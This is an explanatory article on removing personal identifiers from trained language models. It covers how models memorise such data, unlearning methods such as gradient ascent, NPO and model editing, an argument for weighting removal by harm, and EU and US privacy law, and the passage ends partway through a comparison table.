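# Risk-weighted forgetting of personal identifiers in language models

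## How language models store personal identifiers and how they are removed

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on large collections of writing, much of it from the public web, that contain the names, email addresses, phone numbers and sometimes bank details of people who never agreed to be included. The trained model can reproduce some of these details. In 2021, the South Korean chatbot Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes the lawsuit that followed as the first against an AI system under the country's data protection law.

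Risk-weighted forgetting is the proposal that developers who remove personal identifiers from a trained model should work hardest on the ones whose exposure would do the most harm. Most existing removal methods don't measure harm and apply the same pressure to every item on the removal list. The effect of adding risk weights would depend on how identifiers get into a model and how the standard methods remove them.

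In *UnPII*, Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026) define personally identifiable information (PII) as any data that can identify an individual directly or indirectly. They sort it into twelve categories, covering data such as names, dates of birth, passport numbers, fingerprints, court records and browsing history. A postcode or gender rarely identifies someone alone, but it can do so indirectly when combined with other data. An attribute is a type of information, such as a phone number, and a value is one person's instance of it, such as the digits of that person's number.

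Unlike much general knowledge, most personal identifiers can't be inferred from related facts. A model can infer a good deal about a city from other facts about its country, but *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another person's, or from a birthday. So when a model produces the right number, either it stored the number during training or the prompt revealed it.

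### How a value gets into the weights

During training the model reads a passage token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a passage $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

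$$\ell(x,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$. Nothing in this formula separates a rule of grammar from a stranger's phone number. Raising the probability of either one lowers the loss.

Whether a model memorises a passage depends on a few factors that have held up well across studies. The review *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) found that memorisation grows with the number of parameters, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt. It cites a result that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reproduces at least 1% of its training data when prompted with the right openings. According to the literature summary in *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition has the broadest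 support of these factors, and larger models need fewer repeats. Removing duplicates before training can reduce memorised output tenfold, according to a result cited in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) confirms that the memorisation rate rises with size within a model family, but the rate varies widely between families, and a more capable model does not necessarily memorise more.

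### Completing a passage versus answering a question about a person

A model might complete an email signature with the correct phone number but fail to give that person's number when asked for it directly. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to separate these two abilities. A model has *memorised* a value if some sequence from its training data prompts it to produce that value. It can *associate* the value with its owner if an attacker without access to the training data can write a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, that makes the model produce it. Both definitions assume that the model always picks its most probable next token.

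They tested this on GPT-Neo models, whose training data included about 600,000 emails from the Enron Corporation. They excluded Enron's own addresses, since anyone can guess firstname.lastname@enron.com, and kept 3,238 pairs of a name and an address. Given the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, the largest model (2.7 billion parameters) completed 8.8% of the addresses correctly. Given 50 tokens, it completed 5.5%. When the prompt only stated the person's name and asked for the address, the same model got one of the 3,238 right. The best name-based prompt imitated the header of a forwarded email and reached 1.2%, which the researchers attributed to memorisation of a familiar text pattern.

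Accuracy rose sharply to 37% when the prompt also included five worked examples from the target's email domain. But a simple rule that guessed addresses from those examples scored 47%, so the model's score is poor evidence that it had stored anything. A larger model, with 20 billion parameters, did somewhat better at actually associating people with their identifiers. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it correctly predicted about 3% of email addresses and 1% of phone numbers.

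The guessing problem also affects passage completion. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each target already appeared in the prompt, using three multilingual models and 32 languages. It defined this overlap as the longest shared run of characters divided by the length of the target. In the largest model, overlap averaged 90% for email addresses completed correctly and 50% for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 85% and 18%, and many of the correct completions followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Recovery fell to nearly zero when the researchers restricted the test to prompts with little overlap.

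This is a serious objection to older leak counts. It also affects removal, because editing methods take their list of leaked items from such tests, as Luo and colleagues note. It doesn't show that models store no personal values, since the study covers only emails and phone numbers, and its three models are fairly old, with at most 13 billion parameters. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026) still reports successful extraction, including across languages. Luo and colleagues also add a third route to Huang's two, in which a model may give a real value in reply to a generic request for "some phone numbers", without a passage or name in the prompt.

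### The goal of unlearning

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give individuals a right to request deletion of their personal data. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but a personal identifier stored in a language model is harder to remove because it is spread over weights that the model also uses for other purposes.

The full training set $D$ consists of the examples to remove, called the *forget set* $D_f$, and the remaining examples, called the *retain set* $D_r$. Researchers define successful unlearning as changing the trained model so that it behaves like a model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Because training involves randomness, exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of weights as retraining would,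 and agreement on a finite list of test prompts isn't enough. Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement of an identical distribution under stated assumptions.

Retraining a model to remove identifiers takes a lot of computation. Jeon and colleagues report that LLaMA2 7B, a small model by current standards, originally took 184,320 GPU hours to train, or about 21 years on a single processor. Deletion requests arrive one after another, and each would require a new run. Jang and colleagues raise the same objection to scrubbing the data beforehand and to training with differential privacy (a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the result), because a new request after deployment means training again. Some schemes split the data into shards so that a deletion affects only one part, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025)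 notes that this cannot help a model that has already finished training.

Without a retrained model, there is also nothing to compare an unlearned model against. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made retraining practical by working on a smaller problem. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and taught the material to an existing model in a short extra round of training (fine-tuning). Repeating that round without the authors in the forget set takes little compute and produces the ideal model for comparison. None of the four unlearning methods they tried came close to matching it while leaving the model usable.

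For full-sized models, developers settle for the substitute goal of stopping the model from reproducing the forget set while keeping everything else as it was. Most methods minimise a single quantity, which Xu and colleagues write as a removal loss on the forget set plus a weighted loss on the retain set, sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The methods differ mainly in the removal loss.

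### Gradient ascent

Jang and colleagues took the most direct route. Training lowered the loss on a passage, so to forget the passage they raised it again. At each step the developer runs the model on items from the forget set, computes the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes the loss larger. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the response that should disappear, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the current model gives to that response. Gradient ascent (GA) then amounts to minimising

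$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_f|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

the average log-probability of the unwanted responses.

The factor $1/|D_f|$ gives every item in the forget set equal weight. In a set of a thousand items, a passport number and a gender each have a weight of one thousandth. Jang and colleagues also apply the same stopping standard to every sequence, counting it as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces unseen text on average. They measure this both by the overlap between the model's continuations and the true text from many starting points, and by the share of tokens that the model's top guess gets right.

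A well-known defect of the method is that the loss keeps falling after the response has become practically impossible, because a log-probability has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simple classifier that an item already forgotten keeps changing the weights as strongly as before. On the TOFU data, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish, which the paper called catastrophic collapse. The usual remedy is to add the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that the model continues to train on what it should keep while it forgets the rest. Jeon and colleagues object that a developer may not have a retain set.

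### Preference methods

Another family borrows from the way developers teach models good manners. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, for training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person has marked as better. To use it for forgetting, the developer makes the memorised value the worse response, $y_f$, and a refusal such as "I don't know" the better one, $y_p$. The loss is

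$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{|D_f|} \sum_{D_f} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)} \right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first ratio measures how much more probable the refusal has become since unlearning began, and the second does the same for the memorised value. The loss shrinks as the first ratio grows relative to the second, and the constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the training pressure weakens. The loss again gives every pair equal weight, and a developer who uses one stock refusal, as Jeon and colleagues do, trains the model to give the same answer whether the question concerns a salary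 or a street address.

DPO works less smoothly for unlearning than in its original use. Maini and colleagues found it unstable and hard to optimise, so they instead trained the model directly on a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer", together with retain data. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in either way tended to give such answers to common-sense questions as well.

Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps the unwanted half of the pair and drops the preferred half:

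$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1}{|D_f|} \sum_{D_f} \log\!\left( 1 + \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta} \right).$$

The "1 +" inside the logarithm makes the difference. As the response becomes improbable, the ratio goes to zero and the loss levels off at zero instead of falling forever. Zhang and colleagues show that each item's push on the weights equals its push under gradient ascent times a factor

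$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models are identical and $W$ is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $W$ falls to about 0.18 when the response is ten billion times less probable than before. A long response can become that improbable through modest drops in each token's probability, because these probabilities are multiplied together. In the simple classifier, the weights move away from their starting point logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to forget 10% of the data to a meaningful standard while largely preserving the model.

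NPO scales the update for each item by a factor that depends only on how far the model has already forgotten that item. A credit card number and a job title at the same stage of forgetting therefore get the same factor.

### Rewriting the stored value directly

Model editing computes a change to a few chosen matrices instead of gradually adjusting all the weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, attention layers move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Editing methods assume that models store facts in the feed-forward layers, and they treat the last matrix $W$ of such a layer as a lookup table. The key is an input vector $k$ that represents the text so far, and the value is an output vector $m$ that influences the prediction.

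Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built the best-known method of this kind, MEMIT, to update facts such as which sport an athlete plays. It was not meant for privacy. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it as the representative of its class. Its derivation starts from the assumption that training left the original matrix $W_0$ at the best least-squares fit to all the pairs it stores. To add new pairs, one looks for the matrix that best fits old and new together:

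$$W_1 = \arg\min_{W} \left( \sum_{\text{old } i} \lVert W k_i - m_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{\text{new } i} \lVert W k_i - m_i \rVert^2 \right).$$

Stack the new keys as columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the new values as columns of $M_1$, and do the same for the old keys in $K_0$. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the condition that $W_0$ already satisfied gives the change in closed form:

$$\Delta = (M_1 - W_0 K_1)\, K_1^{\top} \left( K_0 K_0^{\top} + K_1 K_1^{\top} \right)^{-1}.$$

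The first bracket is the difference between what the layer should return for the new keys and what it returns now. The inverse at the end protects existing content by shrinking the change in directions where the old keys are concentrated. Nobody has a list of the old keys, so the editor estimates $K_0 K_0^{\top}$ from a sample of ordinary text and multiplies it by a constant that sets the balance between preserving old content and storing new content.

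Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, turned the equation to privacy. They first collect passages that make the model emit a real email address, phone number or web address. Then, for each one:

1. They run the model on the 200 tokens that precede the value in the training data. The internal representation of the last token supplies the key at each layer.
2. They search by gradient descent for a final-layer state that makes a harmless dummy likely instead, such as mail@domain.com for an email address.
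3. They estimate how much each layer contributed to the original output and assign it the same share of the new state. Those shares are the new values.
4. They compute $\Delta$ for every layer and add it to the weights.

MEMIT, by contrast, ties its key to the subject's name, so it edits an association, whereas Ruzzetti and colleagues edit a memorised passage. They report that their edit also blocks questions that use only the name, although they never trained it on such questions. It is debatable whether replacing a value counts as unlearning. Qiu and colleagues point out that editing aims for a known new state, whereas unlearning removes information without necessarily replacing it. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remnants of the old value.

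The sum over new pairs is unweighted, so every edit counts equally. Every item of a type gets the same dummy, and a single constant sets the balance between old and new pairs for the whole batch. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME, an earlier single-fact method, as solving the same problem with a strict equality instead of the squared error, so the layer must return the new value exactly. A developer can make either method looser or stricter, but only for all items at once.

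### Uniform forgetting

These procedures all perform *uniform forgetting*, meaning that they apply the same objective at the same strength to every item in the forget set, whatever its type. Each method minimises a sum $\sum_i w_i L_i$ over the items to forget, where $L_i$ is the loss on item $i$ and the weight $w_i$ is the same for every item. This weight is $1/|D_f|$ in the three gradient methods and 1 in the editing equation.

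Even when all identifiers have equal weight, some are changed more than others. For a single edit, the closed-form equation moves a value a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its dummy, where $s = k^{\top}(K_0K_0^{\top})^{-1}k$ is large when the key is unlike the keys already in the layer. A value in an unusual passage therefore moves further than one in boilerplate. Jang and colleagues add up the loss over all the tokens of a sequence, which gives a long postal address more influence than a short code. Maini and colleagues remove that difference by dividing by the length. Qiu and colleagues list later variants that concentrate on the key tokens of a passage and ignore filler. These differences depend on the geometry of the model or the wording of the text, not on the harm a leak would do. Jeon and colleagues criticise existing methods for this and propose multiplying each item's loss by a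 number that rises with its risk.

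## The argument against treating all identifiers equally

Suppose a developer has to remove 100 items from a model, 50 social security numbers and 50 genders, each belonging to a different person. Method A removes everything except 5 of the social security numbers. Method B removes everything except 10 of the genders. Method A is better by the usual measure, the share of items forgotten, with 95% to Method B's 90%.

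Suppose that a leaked social security number does 100 units of harm and a leaked gender does 1. Method A has then left 500 units of potential harm in the model, and method B has left 10. These harm figures are arbitrary, but if the social security number is $h$ times as harmful as the gender, A leaves $5h$ units and B leaves 10, so B is safer for any $h$ above 2. Few people would put $h$ below 2.

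Four premises turn the example into a general argument:

1. Leaked identifiers differ in expected harm.
2. Forgetting makes a model less useful and rarely removes everything, so developers have to decide where to spend their effort.
3. A uniform objective spends that effort according to accidents, such as how many tokens a value has, how well the model knew it at the start, and how many items of its type are in the forget set.
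4. An average score hides the outcome.

The conclusion that risk should guide the allocation follows only if we also assume that developers remove identifiers to prevent harm. Someone who thinks companies owe deletion equally to everyone who asks could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. This is roughly the legal objection, and it is more serious than most doubts about the premises.

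### Expected harm

The expected harm of leaving an item in a model is the probability that someone extracts it multiplied by the damage if they do. Regulators accept that the damage depends on the type of data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the privacy regulators of the EU countries. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) names financial and location data as types that can seriously affect people, in addition to the categories that already have special legal protection. It also lists identity theft, fraud and damage to reputation as risks that vary with the nature of the data.

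Premise 1 would be false if all leaks did about the same damage, or if the most harmful values were so hard to extract that the low probability of a leak offset the high damage. It is implausible that leaking a social security number does about the same damage as leaking a gender. The second possibility is an empirical matter, and the answer could differ between models.

Harm may vary more within a type of identifier than between types. A home address is harmless for many people, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner it may be the most dangerous item in the forget set. Disclosing gender can matter a great deal to a transgender person who hasn't told an employer. The EDPB asks regulators to consider whether the people affected are children or otherwise vulnerable. It also suggests that developers leave out publications that could expose particular people to abuse or physical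 harm.

If this variation were large enough, a table with one score per attribute would be a poor guide. It still wouldn't justify uniform forgetting, because a developer who knew about the person in hiding should try harder to make the model forget that person's address. However, developers usually know the type of a value and rarely know its owner's circumstances.

### A limited budget

Premise 2 claims that forgetting an item degrades the model and that it limits how far the developer can go in forgetting other items. Without the second claim, there would be nothing to allocate. That claim holds for the gradient methods because every update changes the same shared weights and the developer has to stop before the model becomes unusable. Jeon and colleagues list this trade-off among the open problems of unlearning, along with showing that a model has completely forgotten something.

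Risk scores are useful only if forgetting works to some extent but is incomplete or has drawbacks, as with current methods. If a method could remove any item fully and without drawbacks, or if retraining took little enough compute to repeat for every request, the developer should simply remove everything. If forgetting never worked at all, the developer would have to rely on filters or withdraw the model.

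Developers also have limited time and can run only so many tests. Jeon and colleagues suggest collecting deletion requests in batches and applying them in the developer's regular release cycle, so some requests have to wait. The EDPB points out that a model's success against well-known attacks is evidence only that it resists those attacks. A developer can always try another kind of attack, and so has to choose which identifiers to test further.

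### Where uniform pressure goes

Equal weights don't produce equal forgetting, and under gradient ascent the difference appears at the very first step. Take one token of a memorised value, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to it. Before computing probabilities, the model computes a raw score for every possible token, called a logit. Gradient ascent makes $\log p$ smaller, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is

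$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

If the model assigns 99% probability to the next digit of a passport number, the push on that logit is 0.01. If it assigns only 50% to a job title, the push is 0.5, fifty times as strong. So at the start the method pushes least on the items that the model predicts with the highest probability. The push on the passport number grows as its probability falls, but by then unlearning the other items may have made much of the change that the model can undergo before it degrades. Negative preference optimisation starts out the same way and has the same property.

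Equal weighting also gives more influence to the identifiers that appear most often in the forget set. Nearly all real deletion requests would probably contain a name, many would contain an email address, and few would contain a passport number. If a batch has 90 names and 10 passport numbers, the names supply 90% of the terms in the loss. If the developer sums the loss over tokens, longer identifiers also count for more than shorter ones.

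Uniform forgetting can still give a good result by chance. A social security number has several tokens and a gender usually has one, so summing over tokens happens to give more weight to the more dangerous value. If such accidents reliably matched harm, uniform forgetting would leave the fewest leaks in the most harmful types, and premise 3 would fail in practice. The derivation shows only that uniform methods have no mechanism to produce this match, so researchers have to check for it by counting the remaining leaks separately for each type.

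### What an average hides

In the example, the score of 95% was correct but didn't show which items were left. More elaborate scores can have the same defect. Jeon and colleagues judge their models by the harmonic mean of three quantities: accuracy in forgetting the targets, performance on material without personal identifiers, and forgetting of similar items outside the forget set. A harmonic mean drops sharply when any of the three is low. But the forgetting accuracy is itself an average over items, so five leaked social security numbers lower it as much as five leaked genders. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives no worst-case guarantee.

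This premise would be wrong if all methods failed in the same proportions. If A and B missed the same mix of social security numbers and genders, the plain average would rank them correctly, because the method with fewer misses would also leave less harm. Researchers could also largely avoid the problem by publishing results for each type of identifier, as Jeon and colleagues do in heatmaps. Another remedy is to weight every item by its harm, which in the example would give A about 90% and B 99.8%.

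### Names cost more to forget

Removing some identifiers makes a model less useful than removing others, and the example so far leaves out this difference. A social security number belongs to one person and has almost no use beyond identifying them, so a model loses very little when it can no longer produce it. A name may belong to thousands of people, and users have good reasons to ask about some of them.

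OpenAI accidentally demonstrated this in late 2024. Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that ChatGPT responded to requests for the name "David Mayer" with an error message and then ended the conversation. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Including the name anywhere in the prompt triggered the error, as did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

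The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed three more names on his blog: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that many of the six had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the company had almost certainly added a filter to the consumer app and left the model's weights unchanged.

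The filter caused problems for people who had nothing to do with any complaint. In an article that the AI Incident Database (2024) reproduces, the journalist Benj Edwards pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people probably share the name David Mayer. A teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Edwards also noted that a website owner could abuse the filter by adding a blocked name to the site's text, which would prevent ChatGPT from processing the page.

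The filter also probably did not protect anyone called David Mayer. Much of the speculation centred on the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who told the Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would discuss him as "David de Rothschild". The filter therefore blocked one form of his name but left information about him available under another.

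A filter is cruder than unlearning, and six names are a small sample. But a training method that makes a name less probable everywhere would do the same kind of damage, and that damage would be harder to notice than an error message. It is usually better to target the association between a person and a private detail than the name itself. The model can still use "David Mayer" as a name as long as it no longer connects one particular David Mayer with his address.

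Developers should therefore compare the harm they avoid with the usefulness they give up. Suppose that forgetting a social security number avoids 100 units of harm and loses 1 unit of usefulness, while forgetting a name avoids 5 and loses 10. The social security number then has 20 times the priority of the name if developers consider harm alone, but 200 times if they consider harm avoided per unit of usefulness lost. With other figures the order could reverse, and a moderately harmful item could come before a more harmful one because forgetting it loses much less usefulness.

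### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to deletion only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a comparable right. Both rights have exceptions, but neither law makes the right weaker for a postcode than for a passport number. If someone has a valid claim to the deletion of a postcode, a developer can't justify leaving it in the model because its risk score is low.

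This is a problem for Jeon and colleagues' claim that risk scores permit "lighter treatment of low-risk cases" and make a company's compliance cheaper and easier to defend. If lighter treatment leaves the value extractable, compliance could be harder to defend, because the recorded score would show that the company had knowingly done less than it could. Jeon and colleagues note that no lawyers have reviewed their risk factors.

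These laws may cover a model's weights as well as databases. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data falls under the GDPR. In its opinion, the EDPB answered that regulators must decide case by case. They can't rely on a mere claim of anonymity, and can treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about people, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant "for any data subject".

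That standard applies to each person, and an average can't satisfy it. In the example, method A still exposes five people and method B exposes ten, so neither produces an anonymous model, even though B's leaks are nearly harmless.

When regulators decide how to respond to a violation, they may consider the risks to the people affected, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. The possible measures range from a fine to deleting part of the data, the whole dataset or the model itself. Velli (2024), a legal commentary on the opinion, notes that erasure may be technically complex for models that learn from data.

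The EDPB's opinion offers little to a developer who wants to rely on unlearning. The EDPB mentions unlearning among examples of safeguards that can help to justify using the data. A company could let people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the company can repeat the leak and assess unlearning techniques. It could also train the model further to "remove or suppress personal data". The EDPB generally treats these measures as additions to a company's existing legal duties, and it sets no test for when an unlearned model satisfies a request for erasure.

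### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. One amendment, which the dentists' association CED (2026) reproduces, covers what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as data about health or religion. A company that finds such data in its AI training set or model would have to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent its disclosure to third parties.

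The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the text on 21 October 2026, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position covers only sensitive data that is in the training material incidentally, and the company may use blocking instead when deletion is technically impossible. Agence Europe reported that an earlier draft from the Cypriot presidency gave re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort.

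None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February, after which the institutions will negotiate a common text.

These versions all make the exception depend on how hard the data is to remove. None allows a company to leave sensitive data accessible on the grounds that a leak would do little harm. The fallback is also the technique OpenAI used on David Mayer, and it has the same weakness. The EDPB notes that measures that control a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting the data.

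There may still be some room for a risk score. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) criticises the drafts for leaving "disproportionate effort" undefined and for giving little guidance on how to erase data from a trained model. An obvious way to judge whether effort is disproportionate is to compare it with the harm that removal would prevent. But the provision would cover only the special categories, so it wouldn't help a developer decide between a bank account number and a job title.

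The Council's decisions on ordinary identifiers were mixed. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, under which data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. That definition could have removed some weakly identifying values from the law's scope, and it was the closest any of these proposals came to a legal ranking of identifiers. The Council did add a more limited rule that pseudonymised data isn't personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind it.

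The Council also wants to state explicitly that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" and says it would make such processing lawful almost automatically. But KIberblick expects that companies would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people affected. On either reading, fewer erasure requests could rely on the claim that the training was unlawful, and more would have to rely on the right to object, which the Council's text keeps.

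### Ranking above a legal minimum

The legal objection defeats the idea that a low score can excuse a company from deleting something. It doesn't defeat risk-weighted forgetting, because a developer can treat the law as a minimum and use risk for the decisions that the minimum leaves open. Let $p_i$ be the probability that someone can still extract item $i$ after forgetting, $h_i$ the harm if they do, and $\tau$ the highest probability that the law tolerates. The developer's problem is then

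$$\min \sum_i h_i\, p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i \le \tau \ \text{ for every } i,$$

while keeping the model usable. Harm doesn't appear in the constraint, so every gender and postcode has to meet the same limit as a passport number. If no available method can achieve that, the developer has to find another solution, such as retraining, and can't use the scores to choose whose data stays in.

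Within the constraint, the developer can use risk to decide which requests to process first. When requests arrive faster than the developer can process them, social security numbers go into the next batch and job titles into a later one that still meets the legal deadline. The developer can also use risk to decide how strongly to forget each item, pushing the most harmful ones well below $\tau$ in case the estimate of $p_i$ is too low. Jeon and colleagues' multiplier suits this approach fairly well because it raises the loss on risky items and never lowers it below the uniform level. However, because the items compete, the developer still has to check that the low-risk ones meet the limit.

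The third use is to set the standard of proof. Nobody can observe $p_i$ directly, so the developer has to estimate it from failed attacks. If 300 independent extraction attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that this kind of attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts. It makes sense to run the extra tests on passport numbers before genders.

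The EDPB's opinion gives some support to testing some identifiers less thoroughly than others. It allows regulators to expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only a company's employees can use. It also says that the checks a company makes before deploying someone else's model may vary with the type and degree of risk. It doesn't apply the same reasoning to different types of identifier, so a developer who cited it to justify testing genders less thoroughly would be arguing by analogy.

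## Sensitivity and permanence: how much harm, and for how long

A developer who ranks identifiers above the legal minimum needs to estimate $h_i$, the harm that follows if someone extracts item $i$. That harm depends largely on the identifier's sensitivity and permanence. Sensitivity is how much exposure harms the person the identifier belongs to, and permanence is how hard it is for that person to change or revoke it afterwards. Leaked card numbers and social security numbers can both lead to fraud, but a bank can issue a new card, while most people keep their social security number for life.

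### What sensitivity means

Sensitivity is different from identifiability, which is how far a value narrows down whom it belongs to. A full name and a work email address identify someone fairly well, but people share both freely on business cards. A diagnosis of epilepsy doesn't identify anyone by itself, since millions of people have it, but a driver can lose their job if an employer connects the diagnosis to their name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2010 *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* gives the example of a list of credit scores, which doesn't distinguish anyone alone but probably would if it included ages, addresses and genders.

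Usefulness to a criminal is another separate property. A fraudster can use a card number, although no cardholder would find the digits embarrassing. Knowing someone's sexual orientation doesn't help a thief empty their bank account, but they can lose a job or their family if it is exposed. Jeon and colleagues define sensitivity as potential psychological and social harm, and treat usefulness to attackers as a separate factor called usability. Under these definitions, stolen money falls mainly under usability. It seems simpler to count all harm to the person, including lost money, as sensitivity, and to treat usefulness to criminals as one cause of that harm.

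Jeon and colleagues' example scores barely reflect these distinctions. Across their ten single attributes, sensitivity correlates at 0.94 with usability and 0.97 with identifiability. This is partly because none of the ten resembles a diagnosis, which does harm when exposed but identifies nobody on its own. Medical records appear only in combination with a name, and the combinations have no separate sensitivity scores.

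### Official gradings

Governments were grading personal data long before anyone tried to remove it from language models. While NIST was drafting its guide, it told US agencies that "all PII is not created equal" and asked them to distinguish the "diamonds" from the "toothbrushes", as Route Fifty's *NIST proposes risk-based approach to guarding personal data* (2009) reported. The final guide has three levels, based on the harm that a breach could do:

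- Low: nothing worse than inconvenience, such as having to change a phone number.
- Moderate: financial loss from identity theft, denial of benefits, public humiliation, discrimination or possible blackmail.
- High: serious physical, social or financial harm, with potential loss of life or livelihood, or wrongful detention.

To choose a level, an agency considers six factors: how easily the data identifies people, how many people it covers, how sensitive each field is, why the agency holds it, whether the law requires protection, and who can access it and from where. NIST lets a factor that points to a high level override one that points to a low level, rather than averaging them. Organisations also often rate any dataset containing a social security number as at least moderate.

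A developer can't copy these levels directly into $h_i$, because they include harm to the agency, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, and apply to whole datasets. An agency may raise the level because a dataset is large. A leak of 25 million phone numbers is much worse than a leak of 25, but no individual owner is harmed more.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Handbook for Safeguarding Sensitive Personally Identifiable Information* (2012) sets a single threshold, classing information as sensitive if its loss could cause "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". Social security, passport, driver's licence and financial account numbers meet this threshold on their own. Medical information, immigration status, religion and account passwords meet it only when linked to someone's identity. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* registry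 uses nearly the same definition. It adds that fingerprints and iris scans are sensitive on their own, and that a date of birth, a criminal history or the last four digits of a social security number become sensitive next to a name.

The pairing rule suits language models well, because the developer usually wants to remove the association with a person and not the detail itself.

European law has a very different list. The GDPR's *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* covers data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process any of this unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

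Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't list social security numbers, passport numbers, bank details or home addresses. The categories it does list seem to share a risk of discrimination and persecution, and an account number rarely exposes anyone to either. National identification numbers are still regulated, since Article 87 lets each member state set its own conditions for using them.

California combines the two approaches. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is "Personal Information"?* counts social security numbers, passport numbers, financial information and precise location as sensitive. The statute, as quoted by the law firm Revision Legal, also includes immigration status, religious beliefs, union membership and, after an amendment, neural data. It counts a card number as sensitive only in combination with any code or password needed to access the account.

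| Value | DHS | Article 9 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | Sensitive alone | Not listed | Sensitive |
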